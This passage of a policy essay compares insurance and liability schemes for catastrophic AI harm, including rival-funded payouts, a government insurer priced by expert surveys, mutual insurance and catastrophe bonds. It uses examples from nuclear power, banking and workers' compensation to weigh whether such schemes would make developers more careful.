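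### Making rivals pay

Friedman's proposal would make the other leading developers jointly pay whatever the developer at fault could not. It copies the state funds that charge surviving insurance companies to pay the claims of failed ones. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula could estimate from its computing power and AI revenue, much as the FDIC uses formulas to set each bank's premium.

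In the illustration, the company at fault pays $50 billion and its rivals owe $450 billion. Four rivals with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent under the formula would owe $180 billion, $135 billion, $90 billion and $45 billion. The rivals' combined expected cost is $4.5 billion a year, which gives them a reason to watch one another and to share methods that make AI safer. Friedman thinks they might also insure one another, as many of the largest American law firms do.

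The nineteenth-century clearing houses worked on this principle, although after 1873 they often acted too late. AI developers would find inspection harder, since each would have to show competitors its most valuable secrets. The formula also ignores how careful a company is, so two with the same computing power and revenue would owe the same share. A bill for $180 billion could bankrupt a developer that had done nothing wrong, which would spread the failure through the industry.

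### A government insurer that charges in advance

Under Trout's scheme, the government would insure developers against disasters that no private insurer could cover. Developers training models above a certain size would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. For the developer in the illustration, a fair fee for full cover would be $5 billion a year.

An agency would estimate the damage from each kind of disaster and get the probabilities from a regular survey of experts, including the developers themselves. To encourage honest answers, the survey would pay people whose answers were more common than others had predicted. For example, if everyone expects 25 percent of respondents to say that a certain disaster has more than a 1 percent chance of happening, but 40 percent say so, that answer scores the logarithm of 40 ÷ 25, or 0.47. The opposite answer scores the logarithm of 60 ÷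 75, or −0.22. If most people answer honestly, an honest answer earns the most on average.

Developers would still want to understate the danger, because lower estimates mean lower fees. Trout would therefore ignore a company's own answers when setting its fee, make sure most respondents were independent, and fine anyone who colluded.

The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more to projects with many backers. Under the usual formula, a project that gets $1 million from each of four companies ends up with $16 million, while one that gets $4 million from a single company receives nothing extra.

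Trout criticizes the American scheme for nuclear power because it based each plant's fee on its maximum output, which gave operators no reason to run the plant more carefully. But Trout recommends a fee that depends on the size of the training run. A careful developer would pay less than a careless one with a training run of the same size only if the survey could distinguish between them.

### Private insurance and catastrophe bonds

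Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, prefers a narrow form of compulsory private insurance. It would apply to a few major developers and cover only the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, since customers already punish companies for smaller failures. A single specialist insurer would provide the cover, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. Developers could not meet the requirement by insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries.

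A mutual would spread losses among developers, as Friedman's scheme would, but it would collect premiums beforehand and employ its own inspectors. Its weakness is that its members would all be in the same business, so a disaster large enough to empty the fund would probably also make it hard for the other members to refill it.

Outside insurers do not want much of this risk. Anthropic told investors that catastrophic losses could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that the filing also mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". After losing $32.5 billion in the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism or limited their cover so sharply that the government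 had to intervene. A private insurance requirement for AI developers could easily lead to government backing too.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes raising the money from investors instead. A developer would set up a separate company to sell catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. The company would keep the investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a high return in ordinary years, but if a defined disaster happened, their money would go to the victims.

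The proposal assumes that investors would lose 2 percent of their money in an average year and would want an additional return of four to six times that for taking such an uncertain risk. The developer would pay 2 + (4 to 6) × 2, or 10 to 14 percent a year. If five developers each paid $10 million, their $50 million would support bonds worth roughly $350 million to $500 million, at most 0.1 percent of the harm in the illustration. If the market grew to the hoped-for $5 billion, the bonds would still cover only 1 percent.

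The bonds might be more useful for the prices they produced. Each developer's payments would rise or fall with an independent index of its safety practices, and if nobody would buy the bonds at a plausible price, that would suggest the danger was greater than developers had assumed. The price would be an imprecise measure of the danger, however, because a disaster would also hit AI shares, and investors would want a higher return for the risk of losing money when those shares were falling.

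Writing the terms would be difficult. Payment could depend on a court judgment, which is accurate but slow, or on a measurable event, which is quick but may not match the harm. Credit Suisse's bondholders are still in court over whether the terms of their bonds allowed a write-off, even though those terms referred to much more familiar events.

### Do insurers reduce risk?

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argued in the online magazine *Lawfare* that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that makes developers safer. Trout (2026) replies to them in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. Trout now works for a company that sells AI insurance, but did the research before joining.

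Both sides accept that insurance creates moral hazard, and Trout admits that insurers sometimes protect their customers from lawsuits instead of preventing harm. After some cyberattacks, insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Trout proposes requiring companies to disclose incidents and making developers liable for catastrophes even if nobody proves negligence. When American states made employers liable for workplace injuries on the same basis in the 1910s, insurers sent in safety engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945.

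Trout argues that the lack of past losses matters less than skeptics think, because every new risk starts without them and testers can cheaply attack an AI system to find its faults. Trout's best evidence comes from nuclear power. In the 1970s insurers estimated the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 per year of reactor operation, while the estimate in a government report was 1 in 20,000. The insurers turned out to be roughly right. A fair premium against $500 billion of harm would be $1.25 billion a year at the insurers' rate and $25 million at the government's.

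This shows that insurers with their own money at risk can beat official estimates, but AI is probably a harder case. Reactors changed slowly, so experience with one year's plants was a good guide to the next year's. A new AI model replaces the last within months. Testers can show that a model sometimes helps with a cyberattack, but an insurer cannot tell from that how often such help will cause $500 billion of damage. Basel's risk weights for mortgages drew on decades of loan records and still failed in 2007.

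Trout answers that even crude premiums would slow the race, because they would rise with a developer's size and activity. That is a reasonable argument for charging something, but such premiums would give a company a reason to do less without giving it a reason to take more care. The flat premiums that American banks paid until the 1990s had the same problem.

None of these schemes could pay for the worst disasters AI might cause. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts that Friedman cites, the median respondent put the chance of AI causing an extinction-level event at 5 percent, and a tenth of respondents put it at 25 percent or more. No fund could compensate anyone after such an event, and Trout acknowledges that governments could not either. A fee that developers pay beforehand could still change what they build, but it would have to be based entirely on experts' estimates. The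 FDIC learned from its losses in the bank failures of the 1980s that it had charged too little, and an insurer could not learn that way from an extinction-level event.
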